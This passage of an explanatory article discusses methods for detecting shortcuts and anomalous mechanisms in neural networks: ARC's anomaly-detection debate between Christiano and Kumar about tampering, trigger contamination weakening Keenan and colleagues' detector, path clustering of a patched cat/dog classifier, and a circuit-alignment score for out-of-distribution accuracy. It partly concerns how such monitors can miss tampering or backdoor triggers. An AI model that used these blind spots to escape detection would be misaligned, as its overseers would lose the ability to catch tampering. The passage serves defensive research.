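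Paul Christiano replied that the detector needs only one explanation that covers the trusted examples and fails on the new case, even if other explanations cover both. He didn't think Kumar's scenario was possible, but he wasn't certain and asked for a concrete example.

Christiano also described a related problem from arithmetic. One test for whether n is prime checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but a few other numbers, such as 561, also pass for every x by a kind of coincidence. A number can therefore pass for two quite different reasons, though a slightly modified test quickly separates them. Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that efficient methods could not tell apart, but he had no general argument that such a method must exist.

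Kumar then objected that the approach was unfalsifiable, because if we say that a network "knows" the diamond is gone only when the normal explanation fails, the method succeeds by definition. Christiano replied on the ARC post that people can look for cases that a network intuitively distinguishes but no explanation separates. Once there is a working algorithm, they can also test it on triggers and on real tampering.

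Cases like the one Kumar described are easy to find in image classifiers. For example, a network may label a wolf "dog" because it responds to the wolf's fur and muzzle as it does to a dog's. The normal explanation fully accounts for the label, even though the label is wrong. Looking inside a network can reveal only distinctions that the network makes. Christiano was much less worried about models that are simply mistaken, because further training can correct them. That is reasonable for his purposes, but many errors in image classification are of this kind.

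### When the shortcut is in the trusted set

A shortcut can also pass as normal because the trusted pictures contain it. Suppose the toy dumbbell classifier uses the rule s = 6a − 2, and every trusted picture contains either both metal and an arm or neither. All the variation in the score comes from the arm. In a picture of a bare arm, the arm accounts for the score's whole deviation from the average, just as it does in a picture of a weightlifter with a dumbbell, so the detector accepts the label.

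Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust both the labels in the trusted set and the mechanisms behind them. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the test pictures, the AUC of one version of their detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878, while that of another fell only from 0.984 to 0.931. A different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect. Natural shortcuts, such as the feeders in ImageNet's hummingbird pictures, are often much more common than 5%.

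People can still find such a shortcut by looking at what the normal routes have in common. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network to tell cats from dogs, adding a red patch to most of the cat pictures and a blue patch to most of the dog pictures. The network was right 96.5% of the time on new pictures made the same way. When they chose the patch colours at random, its accuracy fell to 54%, so it had learned little about the animals.

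They sorted the network's responses at four layers into two or three groups each. Nearly all of 10,000 pictures followed one of three paths:

| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in 4,576 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red in 4,567 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | many colours |

The first two paths match patch colour even more closely than they match class. About 99% of the pictures on each path belong to one class, so the paths look right if judged by class alone, but at least 50 cats with a blue patch followed the dogs' path. Anyone who looked at the pictures on each path would soon notice the patches.

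This was an easy case because the researchers had added a bold patch themselves. Ordinary heat maps highlighted the patch too, so the paths were not needed to find it. The paths show only which pictures the network treats alike, not which feature caused the label. In the hair colour network, one path for grey hair contained mostly men in formal suits. The network may have used the suits as evidence, or suits may be common among grey-haired men in the dataset. Changing the clothes in the portraits would help to tell which.

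Inspection also becomes harder as networks grow. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Kroeger and Bindschaedler found 28,712 different paths using only four layers. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the pictures. A team could inspect those 1,000, but a shortcut that affects only a few pictures might be on one of the remaining paths.

### Comparing circuits across kinds of picture

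A shortcut that works in one collection of pictures often fails in another, so a network that reaches a label by different routes in different collections may do badly on new ones. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested this by comparing the circuits behind a network's labels. For each class, they found the circuit in two kinds of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and measured how similar the circuits were on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score is

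circuit alignment = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

If a network's circuits for each class, such as dogs, have a similarity of 0.8 between photographs and cartoons, and circuits for different classes have an average similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.5. The score falls if the dog circuit differs more between photographs and cartoons, or if the circuits for dogs and horses become more alike.

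They computed this score for 48 networks that differed in design and training. Each network trained on three of four kinds of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), and the researchers then measured its accuracy on the fourth. The rank correlation between circuit alignment and that accuracy was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the score ranked the networks perfectly by accuracy. CKA, a common measure of similarity between internal responses, had a correlation of 0.58, though it might have done better if the researchers had computed it directly from the responses instead of from condensed descriptions of the circuits. Accuracy on new pictures of the familiar kinds, which is much easier to measure, had a correlation of 0.73.

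On two larger datasets, the correlations for circuit alignment were 0.82 and 0.79. Banerjee and colleagues also proved a limit on how often the score puts two networks in the wrong order because it used too few kinds of picture:

chance of a wrong order ≤ v / (M × d²)

Here d is the average difference between the two networks' scores, v is the variance of that difference between kinds of picture, and M is the number of kinds. If d is 0.1, v is 0.01 and M is 3, the proof guarantees only that the chance is at most one third. The proof defines the correct order as the order by circuit alignment over all possible kinds of picture. The researchers assumed that this order matches the order by accuracy, which they checked in their experiments but did not prove.

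The score ranks whole networks. Banerjee and colleagues point out that it is not evidence that any single prediction is correct. A network could also score well while relying on a shortcut that holds in every kind of picture. If people hold dumbbells in paintings and cartoons as often as in photographs, a circuit that responds to arms could be much the same in all three.
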